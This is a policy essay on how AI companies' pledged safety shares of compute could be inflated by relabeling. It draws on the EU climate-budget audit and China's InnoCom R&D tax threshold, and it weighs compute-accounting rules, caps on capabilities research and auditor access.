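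## Relabeling measured outside AI: the EU climate budget and a Chinese tax cut

Outsiders can't yet recalculate an AI company's safety share from the company's own records, but people have done something similar in two cases outside AI. The European Union promised to spend a fixed share of its budget on climate action, and its auditors later reviewed the spending. China cut taxes for companies whose research spending passed a fixed share of their sales, and economists found signs of relabeling in the companies' tax returns.

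### One euro in five

The EU promised to spend at least 20% of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action. In June 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced that the EU had met this target by spending €216 billion, or 20.1% of a budget of about €1,075 billion. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's own auditor, estimates in *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (Special Report 09/2022) that the Commission overstated this spending by at least €72 billion. That leaves about €144 billion, or 13% of the budget.

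Much of this spending has several purposes. A railway connects regions and creates jobs, and it may also replace some car journeys. So the Commission counted 100% of any part of the budget that it expected to contribute significantly to helping the climate, 40% of any part that it expected to contribute moderately, and none of the rest. A €10 billion program with a moderate contribution therefore added €4 billion to the total. The Commission had adapted these weights from markers used by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The OECD introduced the markers in 1998 to identify development aid with environmental aims, and didn't intend them to produce exact sums.

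Partial weights suit the budget's equivalent of dual-use work, since an all-or-nothing rule would have to count the whole railway or none of it. But with only three weights, the steps between them are large. An official who upgrades a €10 billion program from moderate to significant adds €6 billion to reported climate spending without changing any project. If a program's real contribution is about 5%, the official has to choose between 0% and 40%, and a spending target gives them a reason to choose 40%.

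The auditors kept the three weights and rescored the largest items. These are their main corrections, in billions of euros:

| Spending | Commission's climate figure | Commission's weight | Auditors' weight | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm payments outside "greening" | 17.5 | 8% | 0% | 17.5 |
| Farms in areas with natural constraints | 16.1 | 100% | 0% | 16.1 |
| Agri-environment-climate measures | 15.7 | 100% | 40% | 9.4 |
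| Organic farming | 7.5 | 100% | 40% | 4.5 |
| Village services and local development | 11.6 | 40% | 0% | 11.6 |
| Rail, from the EU infrastructure fund | 15.3 | 100% | 40% | 9.2 |
| Electricity, from the same fund | 2.8 | 100% | 40% | 1.7 |

The five farm and rural items account for about €59 billion, over 80% of the overstatement. Agriculture made up about half of the climate spending the Commission reported, although EU farms' greenhouse gas emissions had not fallen since 2010.

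### How farm payments became climate spending

The 8% in the first row comes from applying the 40% weight to 20% of direct payments to farmers. These payments come with rules on the environment, food safety, animal welfare and land management, and a farmer who breaks them can lose part of the money. The Commission used 20% as a stand-in for that penalty and treated that share of the payments as making a moderate contribution. Counting 8% of roughly €219 billion gives €17.5 billion.

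According to the European Court of Auditors, actual penalties were well below 20%, and farmers often got only a warning. Small farmers faced no penalties, and governments may have matched the rules to what farmers were already doing. The auditors also considered an 8% contribution insignificant rather than moderate, which would give it a weight of zero on the Commission's scale.

The auditors could look at individual projects in some rural programs. They had sampled 17 village services projects, of which ten concerned local roads and two had a link to climate action. Of 78 local development projects sampled, one had such a link. The Commission had counted 40% of the spending on both programs as climate spending.

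Other corrections are more open to dispute. Direct payments help farms survive climate shocks, and the EU's target covered adapting to climate change as well as limiting it. Payments to farms in difficult areas keep people from abandoning the land, which helps prevent wildfires but also stops forest from growing back. The auditors acknowledged these benefits and called their own figures indicative. So part of the €72 billion reflects honest disagreement about weights, though a 40% weight seems hard to defend for a set of projects that was mostly roads.

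The auditors were lenient about €28 billion of "greening" payments, meant to reward environmentally friendly farming. They counted these as climate spending because the law behind them mentions climate objectives. Yet studies had found that greening changed farming practices on only 2–5% of farmland, since most farmers already met the requirements. The auditors call this deadweight (a lack of additionality), meaning that an activity would have gone ahead without public money. Without the greening payments, the climate share would have been just under 11%.

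### A target met by about a billion euros

Twenty percent of the budget was about €215 billion, so the Commission exceeded its target by only about €1 billion. At least two disputed additions were each larger than that margin.

One addition came from the Connecting Europe Facility, the infrastructure fund in the table. The Commission rescored the fund's transport and energy projects using weights written for the next budget, which raised their contribution from €11 billion to €21 billion. Without this change, the Commission would have reported a climate share of about 19.2%. Under the new weights, the fund's rail projects counted at 100%, while similar projects under the EU's regional funds counted at 40%. The other addition, of €1.5 billion, was an error. The Commission had included money spent by national governments in its reporting on the European Social Fund. Correcting that error alone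 would have brought the share slightly below 20%.

The auditors don't accuse anyone of choosing weights to reach the target, and the Commission may have believed that the newer weights were better. But it made the upward revision after the projects had been chosen, when it could change only the reported figure. If an AI company made a similar change to how it calculates its safety share, an outsider would have good reason to ask for the old calculation alongside the new one.

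The Commission also generally counted planned or committed money rather than money spent, so a project could add to the climate total even if it was delayed or never finished. It counted only benefits, so a road that increased emissions scored zero, the same as a project with no effect on the climate. France, by contrast, scores its national budget from −1 to 3, and reported that 1.7% of it had an unfavorable environmental impact and 6.6% a favorable one. On a similar scale, an AI company could give a negative score to a safety project whose capabilities externality outweighed its benefits.

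### The Commission's replies and the next budget

The auditors had raised many of these problems before. In 2016 they asked for a system to monitor the climate action that actually took place, but the Commission refused, citing the administrative burden on member states. In 2019 they asked it to correct overestimates in rural development by reviewing the weights. It agreed only in part, because it wanted the method to stay stable until the end of the budget period. In 2021 they asked it to assess every year how farm measures affected emissions. It rejected that request too, saying a meaningful assessment needs several years of data.

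These points are reasonable, since the weights are easy to apply and figures from different years are comparable only if the method stays the same. But the argument for stability is hard to reconcile with the rescoring of the infrastructure fund. The funds were treated differently partly because EU law fixed the weights for the rural and regional funds but left the Commission free to change those for the infrastructure fund.

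For 2021–2027 the EU raised the target to 30% and gave several programs their own targets, including 60% for the infrastructure fund. It also set a 37% climate target for its main pandemic recovery program and required funded projects to do no significant harm to the environment. The Commission refined some of the farm and regional weights but kept the basic method. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2022 that most of the earlier problems remained. Some weights still lacked justification, rail projects still got inconsistent treatment, and recovery payments could depend on milestones with no clear link to the climate. The auditors asked for scientific evidence to support the farm weights, the same weight for similar projects, and a separate account of spending that might harm the climate.

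The European Commission's *The European Court of Auditors ECA publishes its annual report* gives a climate figure of €159 billion for 2023, or 38% of spending, including recovery money. The EU may well be spending more on the climate than it did before 2021, but the increase from 20% to 38% doesn't show how much more, because the figure is still calculated with the same basic method.

### A tax cut that began at a threshold

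China's InnoCom program lowers taxes for companies that invest in research and development (R&D). Before 2008, a company that spent more than 5% of its sales on R&D could qualify for a corporate tax rate of 15% instead of 33%. A 2008 reform lowered the standard rate to 25% and made the R&D threshold depend on a company's sales. Companies with sales below 50 million yuan, then about $7.75 million, had to spend 6% of sales on R&D. The threshold was 4% for sales between 50 and 200 million yuan, and 3% above that. Companies also had to apply, pass a special audit, employ enough graduates and sell mostly high-tech products.

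Economists call such a threshold a notch because crossing it changes the whole tax bill, not just the tax on the next yuan. Suppose a company has sales of 1,000 million yuan and a profit of 100 million. If it reports 29 million of R&D, it pays 25 million in tax. If it reports 30 million, it pays about 15 million. The extra million of reported R&D cuts its tax by about 10 million, whether the company spent that million on an experiment or on business travel that it relabeled as R&D.

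The economists Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied tax records from about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year between 2008 and 2011. They counted how many firms reported each level of R&D as a share of sales. Without the tax cut, the number of firms should decline smoothly as the share rises. Instead, the 2011 counts had tall spikes at the thresholds, which they call bunching. Small firms bunched only at 6%, medium firms only at 4% and large firms only at 3%.

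Foreign-owned firms provided a check because, before 2008, they had low tax rates of their own and little reason to join InnoCom. The large ones showed no clear bunching then, but after the reform abolished those rates, they bunched at 3% as well. To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues used firms well away from each threshold to estimate the smooth curve expected without it. Among firms near enough to the threshold to respond, average reported R&D in 2011 was higher than that curve implied, by about 25% for large firms, 17% for medium firms and 10% for small ones.

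### How the accounts revealed relabeling

Bunching doesn't prove relabeling, since firms could have reached the threshold by doing more research. To distinguish the two, Chen and colleagues looked at firms' other administrative expenses. Chinese accounting rules put R&D in that category, together with items such as office salaries, business travel and equipment, but the tax records list R&D separately. If firms were only adding research, there would be no particular reason for the other expenses to change at each threshold.

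They dropped sharply, by 0.8% of sales among large firms, which was more than a quarter of the 3% those firms needed. The drop was 1.3% for medium firms and 1.4% for small ones. Firms showed no such drop at the thresholds for other sizes. They also didn't seem to understate their sales, which would have raised their R&D share too. Tax officials held invoices from the firms' business partners, and managers may not have wanted to report low sales because others judged their performance by sales.

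Relabeling may not explain the whole drop. A firm may have moved money from administration to research, or started to report as research work that it had previously filed as overhead. Firms that sought the tax cut may also have differed in other ways from those that didn't. Chen and colleagues reran their analysis assuming that a quarter of the drop was real, and their main estimates hardly changed.

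To estimate how much R&D was relabeled, they built a model in which each firm weighs the tax saving and the later gains from more research against the cost of that research and the risk of punishment for misreporting. They fitted it to large firms, which accounted for more than 80% of R&D. In the model, relabeling made up 24.2% of reported R&D on average, ranging from 4.3% at the tenth percentile of firms to 42.3% at the ninetieth. Firms in the model relabel only to reach the threshold, so the average covers firms that raised their reported R&D to that level because of the tax cut, not all Chinese R&D.

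The tax cut also led the same firms to do more research, with the median firm raising its real R&D by 16.4%. Among equally productive firms, those that found it hardest to expand their research relabeled the most. An AI company with few safety researchers might be in a similar position, because it couldn't easily turn a fifth of its compute into useful safety experiments by a deadline.

Relabeling also makes research look less productive than it is. Chen and colleagues argue that this explains why R&D seemed to benefit Chinese firms so little. They estimate that doubling real R&D raises a firm's productivity by 9%, well within the range found in other studies, mostly of rich countries. If an AI company pads its safety share, someone comparing the reported compute with the results may similarly conclude that safety research achieves little.

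### Why a threshold can work better than a proportional credit

A threshold looks like a poor design, because a trivial change in a firm's accounts can save it a lot of tax. The usual alternative is a tax credit that grows in proportion to R&D. Chen and colleagues simulated a credit based on the American one, which pays 20% of R&D above a firm's usual level, or about 15% after tax. They compared the two designs by how much tax revenue the government gives up for the extra real research it gets.

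If nobody relabels, the credit is far cheaper, with a cost ratio of 0.15 compared with about 2.5 for InnoCom. With relabeling, the government also pays for research that never happened. Suppose a firm that normally spends 100 on R&D spends 102 because of the credit. If it reports honestly, the government pays 0.3 for the extra 2 units. If 24% of its reported R&D is relabeled, it reports about 134 and receives a credit on 34 units. The government then pays about 5.1 for the same 2 units of research, or about 2.6 per unit. With relabeling at InnoCom's average rate, Chen and colleagues' simulated credit had a cost ratio of 4.13, well above InnoCom's. The two policies cost the same when relabeling under the credit is about 14%.

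The argument depends on how closely officials can check the claims. Any firm with R&D can claim a credit, so the tax office has to spread its audits thinly, which makes relabeling less risky for firms. InnoCom firms have to apply and pass a special audit, so officials can focus on fewer firms. Chen and colleagues assumed this difference because China had no such credit in their data. When they made relabeling as risky under the credit as under InnoCom, firms in the simulation didn't relabel at all, and the credit was the better policy. A threshold can therefore work better than a credit if it is audited more closely.

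Larger tax cuts also led to more relabeling. With a 6% threshold for large firms, lowering the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabeled share by almost ten percentage points. A 6% threshold with a 17% tax rate produced about as much extra research as the actual policy, at a lower cost, because it attracted firms with better research opportunities.

### Applying this to a safety share

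An AI company could naturally count dual-use work at partial weight. The invented lab has 6 units of undisputed safety research and 16 disputed ones: 8 of reward modeling, 5 of reliability and 3 of agent evaluation. If it gives all 16 a weight of 40%, its safety share is 12.4%, which seems fairer than counting none of them (6%) or all of them (22%). But raising reward modeling to 100% brings the share to 17.2%, and raising reliability to 100% as well brings it to 20.2%. The lab would then meet a 20% promise by changing its opinion of two kinds of work, and an outsider might find each change defensible.

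A small weight on a large category could inflate the safety total even more. Suppose the lab argues that its other 78 units of work deserve some credit because they follow safety rules, and applies the Commission's 8%. That adds 6.2 units, more than all of its undisputed safety research. A company that uses partial weights should set them before it knows its totals, and should have to show evidence for any weight above zero on work it would do anyway.

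A safety-share pledge also has a threshold. A company that promised 20% breaks its promise at 19%, so its managers have the strongest reason to reclassify a project when the share is slightly too low. Bunching is hard to detect here because there are too few AI companies for a chart like the one for Chinese firms. A single company reporting 20.1% could have planned its spending well, but an auditor who sees that figure can start by checking the projects the company most recently moved into the safety category.

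The case for thresholds over proportional rewards applies only weakly to AI companies. It depends on the tax office being unable to closely inspect hundreds of thousands of firms. Few companies train the most capable AI models, so one team of auditors could inspect them all under either design. A rule that allowed a company more capabilities compute for each added unit of safety compute might then work at least as well as a fixed minimum, and it would avoid a sudden change in treatment at 20%.

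The most useful idea from the Chinese study may be to check records that people keep for another purpose. If the invented lab moves its 8 units of reward modeling into safety, it has to subtract them from another category. An auditor might find that the product-training budget fell by 8 units in the same quarter, while the product team kept the same staff and released its models on schedule. Team budgets and job logs are good evidence because the people who keep them want them to be right. A product manager who lets the company record her team's compute as safety research may have trouble asking for more compute next quarter.

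This would be harder with a single company than with thousands of firms. Chen and colleagues could compare firms just above a threshold with firms just below it in the same years. A single AI company has only one set of figures, and if its total compute is growing fast, its product-training budget may keep rising even after it has moved 8 units out of that budget.

### Records and legal powers

The Chinese tax office could demand returns, check them against other companies' invoices and punish false claims. The EU's auditors work under a treaty, and for this audit they reviewed internal documents and interviewed officials from 11 Commission departments. Nobody has comparable powers over a safety share that a company promises voluntarily. When US senators asked about OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute for safety, the company could answer without giving a figure, and METR saw Anthropic's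 internal data only because Anthropic agreed.

Legal powers didn't prevent relabeling in either case. Chinese firms relabeled about a quarter of the R&D they reported for a tax cut that required a special audit, and the EU's auditors could only make recommendations, some of which the Commission rejected. The auditors could still recalculate the EU figure because amounts were available for individual programs and measures, which let them replace one weight and work out the new total.

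An AI company could publish a similar table of amounts and weights without giving anyone legal authority over it. Outsiders could then recalculate the share using their own weights. They would still have to trust the company about how much compute each project used and what it was for.

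## Definitions written to resist relabeling

An outsider who wants to recalculate a safety share needs a definition that the company can't stretch. On November 17, 2026, two pairs of researchers published draft definitions of capabilities research for use in pacing, which means deliberately slowing that research, for instance by limiting its compute. A company can comply with such a limit by relabeling some of its capabilities research, so it faces much the same temptation as one that has promised a safety share.

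The drafts aren't fully independent, since Thomas Larsen co-wrote one and commented on the other. They also came early in the debate. A day later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how it would work, and expected policymakers to turn to a flawed version if nobody developed a better one.

### Exceptions to a very broad rule

Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a definition of capabilities work. Restricting the compute it covers should slow AI progress substantially. The restriction should still slow progress when companies rename or rearrange their work to escape the definition. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

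The last requirement reduces disputes, including honest ones, by basing the definition on facts that are easy to agree on. Two engineers may disagree about how much improved data filtering speeds up AI, but they can readily agree that a particular job filters training data.

Westover and Sheffield leave many kinds of work out of the capabilities total, although counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three requirements. They want companies to be able to use their remaining compute to improve safety, and they favor outside access to models because it spreads power and information about what the models can do. The excluded work includes "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", and their support for outside access implies that serving outside customers is exempt too.

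The exceptions are limited to "narrow" work to keep out general research. On a natural reading, building a detector for one kind of lie in one model is narrow, but finding a better way to train models to follow instructions isn't, even if the team cares only about safety. Similarly, connecting a chatbot to a spreadsheet would be narrow product development, but training a better model for the chatbot wouldn't. If the definition proves too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping one or both of the narrow exceptions. That is sensible for a limit on capabilities research, but a safety-share pledge couldn't drop the safety exception, because then no work would count toward the share.

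The definitions are written to count too much work as capabilities rather than too little, because wrongly exempting work can have a larger effect than wrongly counting it. Suppose a company may use 15 units of compute for capabilities. If an auditor wrongly counts one unit of harmless safety work, the company loses a fifteenth of its allowance. If the auditor wrongly exempts a 15-unit training run, the company can do twice as much capabilities research as the limit permits.

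Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, which avoids many disputes. This rule would have to apply to the total compute used for each kind of activity, since agents can split a large job into thousands of small ones. It also works only when the limit or pledge is measured in compute, because a theorist who uses almost no compute still counts as a full person in a pledge measured in staff.

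### Accounts for every workload

Dean and Larsen focus more on record-keeping. They want each company to log everything that runs on its chips, with the owner, chip type, time window and hours used. For a research job, the log also includes the code and datasets. For inference, it includes the model, token count and transcript, except where the company has agreed not to keep the data. An entry for a monitor identifies the workloads it monitors.

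With the code and data on record, an auditor can check a label against what the job did, instead of relying on the name of the team that ran it. But the log has at least one gap. It has a field for whether inference output feeds into training, and no equivalent field for monitoring output. A company could use a monitor's verdicts as rewards when training its next model, and the monitor's entry wouldn't show it.

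Next, the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI classifiers and people sort the workloads. Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also helps safety. Their main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally for any of these purposes. Idle chips, such as spares and newly installed racks, go on a separate line.

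Taken literally, "any" means almost no research counts as non-capabilities research, because even a study of deception has a positive effect on capabilities if it happens to uncover a bug in shared training code. But Dean and Larsen also describe non-capabilities research as having "minimal" capabilities externalities, and internal inference for safety as having no "significant" ones. They acknowledge that a crisp definition is hard to give, but think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't use its non-capabilities compute in a way that greatly advances capabilities.

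That is probably right if the goal is to slow AI down. A safety share is more sensitive to the wording because the safety category is much smaller than the capabilities category.

The company would then publish its allocation, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a number of non-capabilities projects, for example 30, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a fraction *f* of the non-capabilities compute really belongs under capabilities, the chance that a sample of 30 includes some of it is about

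1 − (1 − f)³⁰

This comes to 96% if 10% of the compute is misfiled, 79% if 5% is, and 45% if 2% is. Six reports with fresh samples would raise the last figure to about 97%.

Sampling a misfiled project only helps if someone recognizes that it is misfiled, and the company writes the descriptions. It could describe a set of new training environments as "tests of whether agents cheat", which may even be true. Dean and Larsen want a third-party auditor to verify the disclosure. The auditor should at least compare the sampled descriptions with the code and data in the log. Dean and Larsen name misclassified capabilities compute as one of the weaknesses that worry them most, and recommend that companies state in each report that they aren't misclassifying compute this way.

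They also want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false reports. They would start with the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and move to financial disclosures or direct regulation as soon as possible. They expect a chief executive who might be liable for the numbers to have them checked internally first. That seems right, though the SB 53 framework may be a weak channel. The blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and takes this as evidence that the company will submit one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to.

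### A ceiling instead of a floor

A safety-share pledge sets a minimum for safety work, while Dean and Larsen's proposal caps capabilities work. The two rules would be equivalent if a company used compute only for safety and capabilities, since at least 20% for safety means at most 80% for capabilities. They differ in how they treat borderline projects. If the pledge defines safety loosely, every borderline project that the company can describe as safety counts toward the target. Under Dean and Larsen's cap, the same project counts against the capabilities allowance, even if the company describes it as dual-use.

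The invented lab reached 22% without moving any units, by counting its 16 disputed units as safety research along with its 6 undisputed ones. Under an 80% ceiling on capabilities, most or all of those 16 would count as capabilities along with the other 78, for a total of up to 94, so the lab would have to move up to 14 units out of capabilities. It could still try to relabel them, but it would have to argue that reward modeling for its next product has almost no effect on capabilities, which is much harder than arguing that it has something to do with safety.

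In Dean and Larsen's rough estimate, a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability driven by AI systems doing AI research, by about a year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent AI takeover and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any given detail. Their worked example uses a slightly looser limit of about 20%:

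| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count as capabilities, so the capabilities total falls from 66% to 20%. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to customers, 7 to classifiers and only 7 to non-capabilities research. Non-capabilities research rises from about 6% to 37% of research compute, mostly because the company does much less capabilities research.

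The ceiling is harder to meet by relabeling, but it doesn't replace a promise to do safety work, because a company could meet it by giving all 46 points to customers and doing no extra safety research. The earlier plan from AI Futures Project would set minimums for customers and for safety research. Its simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, and one version of that pause would require companies to spend all their compute on inference. An inspector then wouldn't have to separate safety research from capabilities research, but the companies presumably couldn't run many safety experiments.

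Under a cap on capabilities compute, misfiled work matters somewhat less than its size suggests, because research speed probably rises more slowly than compute. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. On that assumption, cutting capabilities compute from 66% to 15% reduces the pace to about 48% of what it would have been. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit the error in a disclosure to about 6%, even when companies try to evade the audits. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%, and its capabilities research would go about 18% faster than it would at 15%.

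A floor doesn't specify who gives up the compute. A company can take it from customers and leave capabilities research untouched, which works well in the baseline scenario of Gan's model. When customers can lose only a modest amount of service, the best schedule that takes safety compute only from them results in a probability of catastrophe within about one percentage point of that under the best schedule tested that may also cut capabilities research.

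That result depends on the company's starting point. Once capabilities research takes more than about 64% of compute, customers lose less for each reduction in risk if the safety compute comes from research. According to Gan, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that includes free users and internal use as well as research. For a company in that position, a ceiling makes more sense than a floor that takes from customers.

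Two other approaches avoid a general definition. The think tank IFP would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and shift resources away from them once a threshold is passed. A list is easier to apply than a definition, but a company can invent an activity that isn't on it. The other approach is to limit what the research produces. OpenAI's proposed measure, perplexity, would allow this without anyone classifying the work. But thezvi objects that it covers only pretraining. By OpenAI's own figures, perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so a limit on it would have missed most of the progress in between.

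### Other safeguards for a pledge

The easiest safeguard is for a company to publish its definition of safety research before it makes the promise. OpenAI's reply to the senators would have been easy to check against a 2023 list of what counted. But research changes, and a list from 2023 might well have left out monitoring thousands of AI agents at once. A company should be able to amend its definition, as long as it announces the change in advance and applies it only to later periods. If the company also classifies twenty of its past projects as examples when it makes the promise, it will find it harder to classify a similar project differently near the deadline.

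After any change to its definition, the company should restate its past figures under the new one. If the invented lab adds reliability to its category and its share goes from 17% to 22%, last year's figure also rises to 22%, and the apparent progress disappears. Restating past figures doesn't help if a company keeps its definition but gradually interprets it more broadly. To detect that, outsiders need a list of the projects that changed category, with the direction of each change.

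Publishing a narrow and a broad total together would make honest disagreement over what counts as safety research less of a problem. If the lab reported 6% and 22%, readers would see that most of the larger figure comes from disputed work. The lab has to say in advance which total its promise refers to, or it will quote the broad one. Listing dual-use research and operating costs separately is even better.

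The average of the four quarters before the announcement is a safer additionality baseline than the last quarter alone, since a lab planning a pledge could postpone safety work to lower its baseline. The baseline also has to be a share if the promise is a share. Suppose the lab's compute triples to 300 units and its safety research triples to 18. Safety research is then 12 units above the baseline, but its share is still 6%, so the lab hasn't given it higher priority. Even a rising share doesn't prove that the pledge caused the increase, since a frightening incident or a new law could have had the same effect.

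All of this depends on outsiders being able to check the labels. Anthropic has said that outside evaluators will monitor metrics such as its compute allocation, but its records may need work first. Gan quotes Anthropic's registration statement as saying that the company plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors show how the terms of access could limit such a check. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and conversations with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. Their first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, not how OpenAI classifies its compute, but an auditor of a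 safety share would want similar access.

Apollo can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would matter a lot for classification, because the people who ran a project are often the only ones who know why they did it. OpenAI may also request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a redaction or a refused attestation limits its conclusions.

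Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a second essay on pacing that autumn, listing five elements he thinks any AI law should contain. In thezvi's account, the first three are independently audited risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. None of the three covers how to divide compute between safety and capabilities, but such a law could still include a rule on this, for instance by requiring a compute table in every risk assessment. thezvi likes the idea of audited assessments but doesn't know how anyone could specify one that a determined company would find hard to game. A compute table without a definition of safety research would have the same problem.

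### Six kinds of work under four rules

Whether the work disputed in earlier sections counts toward a safety share depends on the rule. The table below shows the result for each kind of work under four rules. "Company's label" is the label chosen by a company that wants the highest figure it can defend. "Stated purpose" is the reason given in the project's written proposal, dated before the project received any compute. Under "Additionality", work counts if the company would have skipped it without the pledge. "No capabilities effect" is Dean and Larsen's test, with "any" softened to "more than minimal".

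| Work | Company's label | Stated purpose | Additionality | No capabilities effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reward model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hallucination reduction | Yes | Depends | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| Agent benchmark | Yes | Often | Mostly no | Depends |
| Interpretability | Yes | Yes | Depends | Mostly yes |
| Misuse monitoring | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | Yes |
| Automated alignment researcher | Yes | Yes | In part | In part |

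Every answer in the first column is yes, so that test excludes nothing. A definition based on stated purpose works better, but only until people learn which words to use. A product team can write "improve user ratings" or "bring the model closer to human intent" in the proposal for its reward model, and both may be true. An auditor could compare the proposal with what the team later reported to its managers.

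Most work on hallucinations fails both later tests because it makes a model more accurate. But training a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing may lower its score on benchmarks that reward guesses, so that work could pass the last test. It might also pass the additionality test if customers dislike the result.

For an agent benchmark, the last cell depends on whether training teams later use the tasks. The company can't be certain of this when it files the compute, so the entry should stay open to correction for at least a year or two.

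Interpretability comes closest to passing every test, but it can still have side effects. Goodfire's work at OpenAI includes using interpretability tools to monitor and debug training runs. Using a tool to diagnose why a run is going wrong may reveal that a model is learning to deceive people, but it may also help save a run that was about to fail for reasons unrelated to safety. The same method could therefore count as safety research in one project and not in another. The additionality cell depends on whether the company had planned the work before its pledge.

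Misuse monitoring easily passes the last test, because blocking a request for a bomb recipe doesn't make a model more capable. But serving customers can also pass, and it isn't safety research. The test can show that work isn't capabilities research, but to count toward a safety share, the work must also be about safety and, if the company promised research, it must be research. Running a monitor isn't research. The additionality cell is mostly "no" because the company would need some monitoring anyway to comply with laws, satisfy customers and protect its reputation.

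In a project to build an automated alignment researcher, training the general agent fails both later tests, but the alignment-specific evaluations and experiments could pass both if the company wouldn't otherwise have paid for them.

Additionality is the hardest of the four rules to apply to individual projects, but it works better for the total. A company could use each project's purpose and its effect on capabilities to decide what counts, then compare the total with its baseline.

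### Useful work that also sells

The main objection to strict rules is that they penalize safety research for being useful. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an undated essay written partly for capabilities researchers, argues that people often wrongly treat alignment as separate from capabilities or opposed to them. It points to past and present research that advanced both, and discusses the incentives for researchers and organizations to work on the overlap. A strict definition removes one of those incentives. Under Dean and Larsen's test, learning rewards from human preferences would have counted as capabilities research from the start, even if its inventors sincerely meant it for safety.

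The harm from a strict rule that excludes dual-use research depends on whether companies still fund that research. Under a voluntary pledge of 10%, a company can spend as much of the other 90% on it as it likes, and has good reason to if the research improves its products. The research then doesn't count toward the pledge but can still be funded. A safety team whose budget depends on the credit would lose some funding, but that loss seems small compared with the benefit of a meaningful safety figure.

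Under a legal cap of 15%, the objection is much stronger. A dual-use safety project that needs 3 units of compute takes a fifth of the company's capabilities allowance, where it competes with research that makes money. The company would probably keep dual-use work with a large commercial benefit and cut projects with a large safety benefit and a slight effect on capabilities, such as testing a new oversight method on a full-sized model. These are often the projects that safety researchers most want a company to do.

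An exception for narrow safety work would allow some of these projects, though a method for overseeing models in general may not count as narrow. Another option is a separate allowance for dual-use safety research, small enough that abuse would be tolerable. If the allowance added 3 points to a 15% cap, a company that spent all of it on plain capabilities research would be using 18%, and under the square-root assumption it would progress about 10% faster. Outsiders could choose the projects from the company's proposals, and the company would have to publish the results. The 3 points are just an example, and an allowance makes the rules more complicated. But counting all dual-use work fully as safety research, to protect the best of it, would bring back the problem the strict rule was meant to solve.

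### What an early commitment costs

Companies also have reason to resist a fixed definition and a fixed share because nobody knows yet how productive safety research will be. Gan tests how much that uncertainty matters. In Gan's model, a lab starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. AI advances from automated coding to better-than-expert ability in 18 months, with an assumed 75% probability of catastrophe along the way. A regulator may raise the safety share, but only within limits on how much service customers lose and how long capabilities are delayed.

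The regulator has to commit to constant shares before learning which of 13 possible technologies is the real one. In some of them safety research is less productive, in some its results carry over poorly to stronger models, and in three of them safety compute also advances capability, which Gan calls spillover. Gan scores each commitment by its regret:

regret = probability of catastrophe under the commitment − probability under the best affordable choice for that technology

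If a commitment leaves a 57% risk and a fully informed regulator could have reached 55%, the regret is two percentage points. The regulator chooses the commitment whose largest regret across the 13 technologies is smallest.

In the ten technologies without spillover, committing early causes very little regret, at most 0.28 points in the main calculations and 1.13 when Gan varies the model's other assumptions. The regulator knows in advance how much customers will lose under each division of compute, and the ranking of the acceptable options hardly changes with the productivity of safety research. Uncertainty about whether safety research will work is therefore a weak reason not to promise a share, at least in this model.

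Regret is much larger when safety research also advances capability (spillover), at 7.2 to 10.7 points across the variants. Much of this comes from promising too little. With spillover, safety research causes less delay and customers lose less, so an informed regulator would have used the slack for more safety research. In one baseline case, knowing in advance whether there was spillover would have cut the worst regret from 5.9 points to zero, while knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not have reduced it.

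This gives some support to the objection about dual-use work, since a side effect on capabilities can make safety cheaper. But it also shows that sorting projects correctly isn't enough, because Gan's regulator sees exactly how much compute goes to safety research and still doesn't know how much that research speeds up capabilities. Measuring that effect requires a before-and-after test like the one Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, since correlations across different models wouldn't measure it.

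Gan's probabilities are assumptions, and the model covers one lab whose rivals don't react. Regret is measured only against other constant shares on a fixed grid, so a rule outside that set might do better. A commitment with low regret can still leave a high risk. If danger continues after the 18 months, one of the chosen commitments leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe, and the informed regulator does hardly any better.

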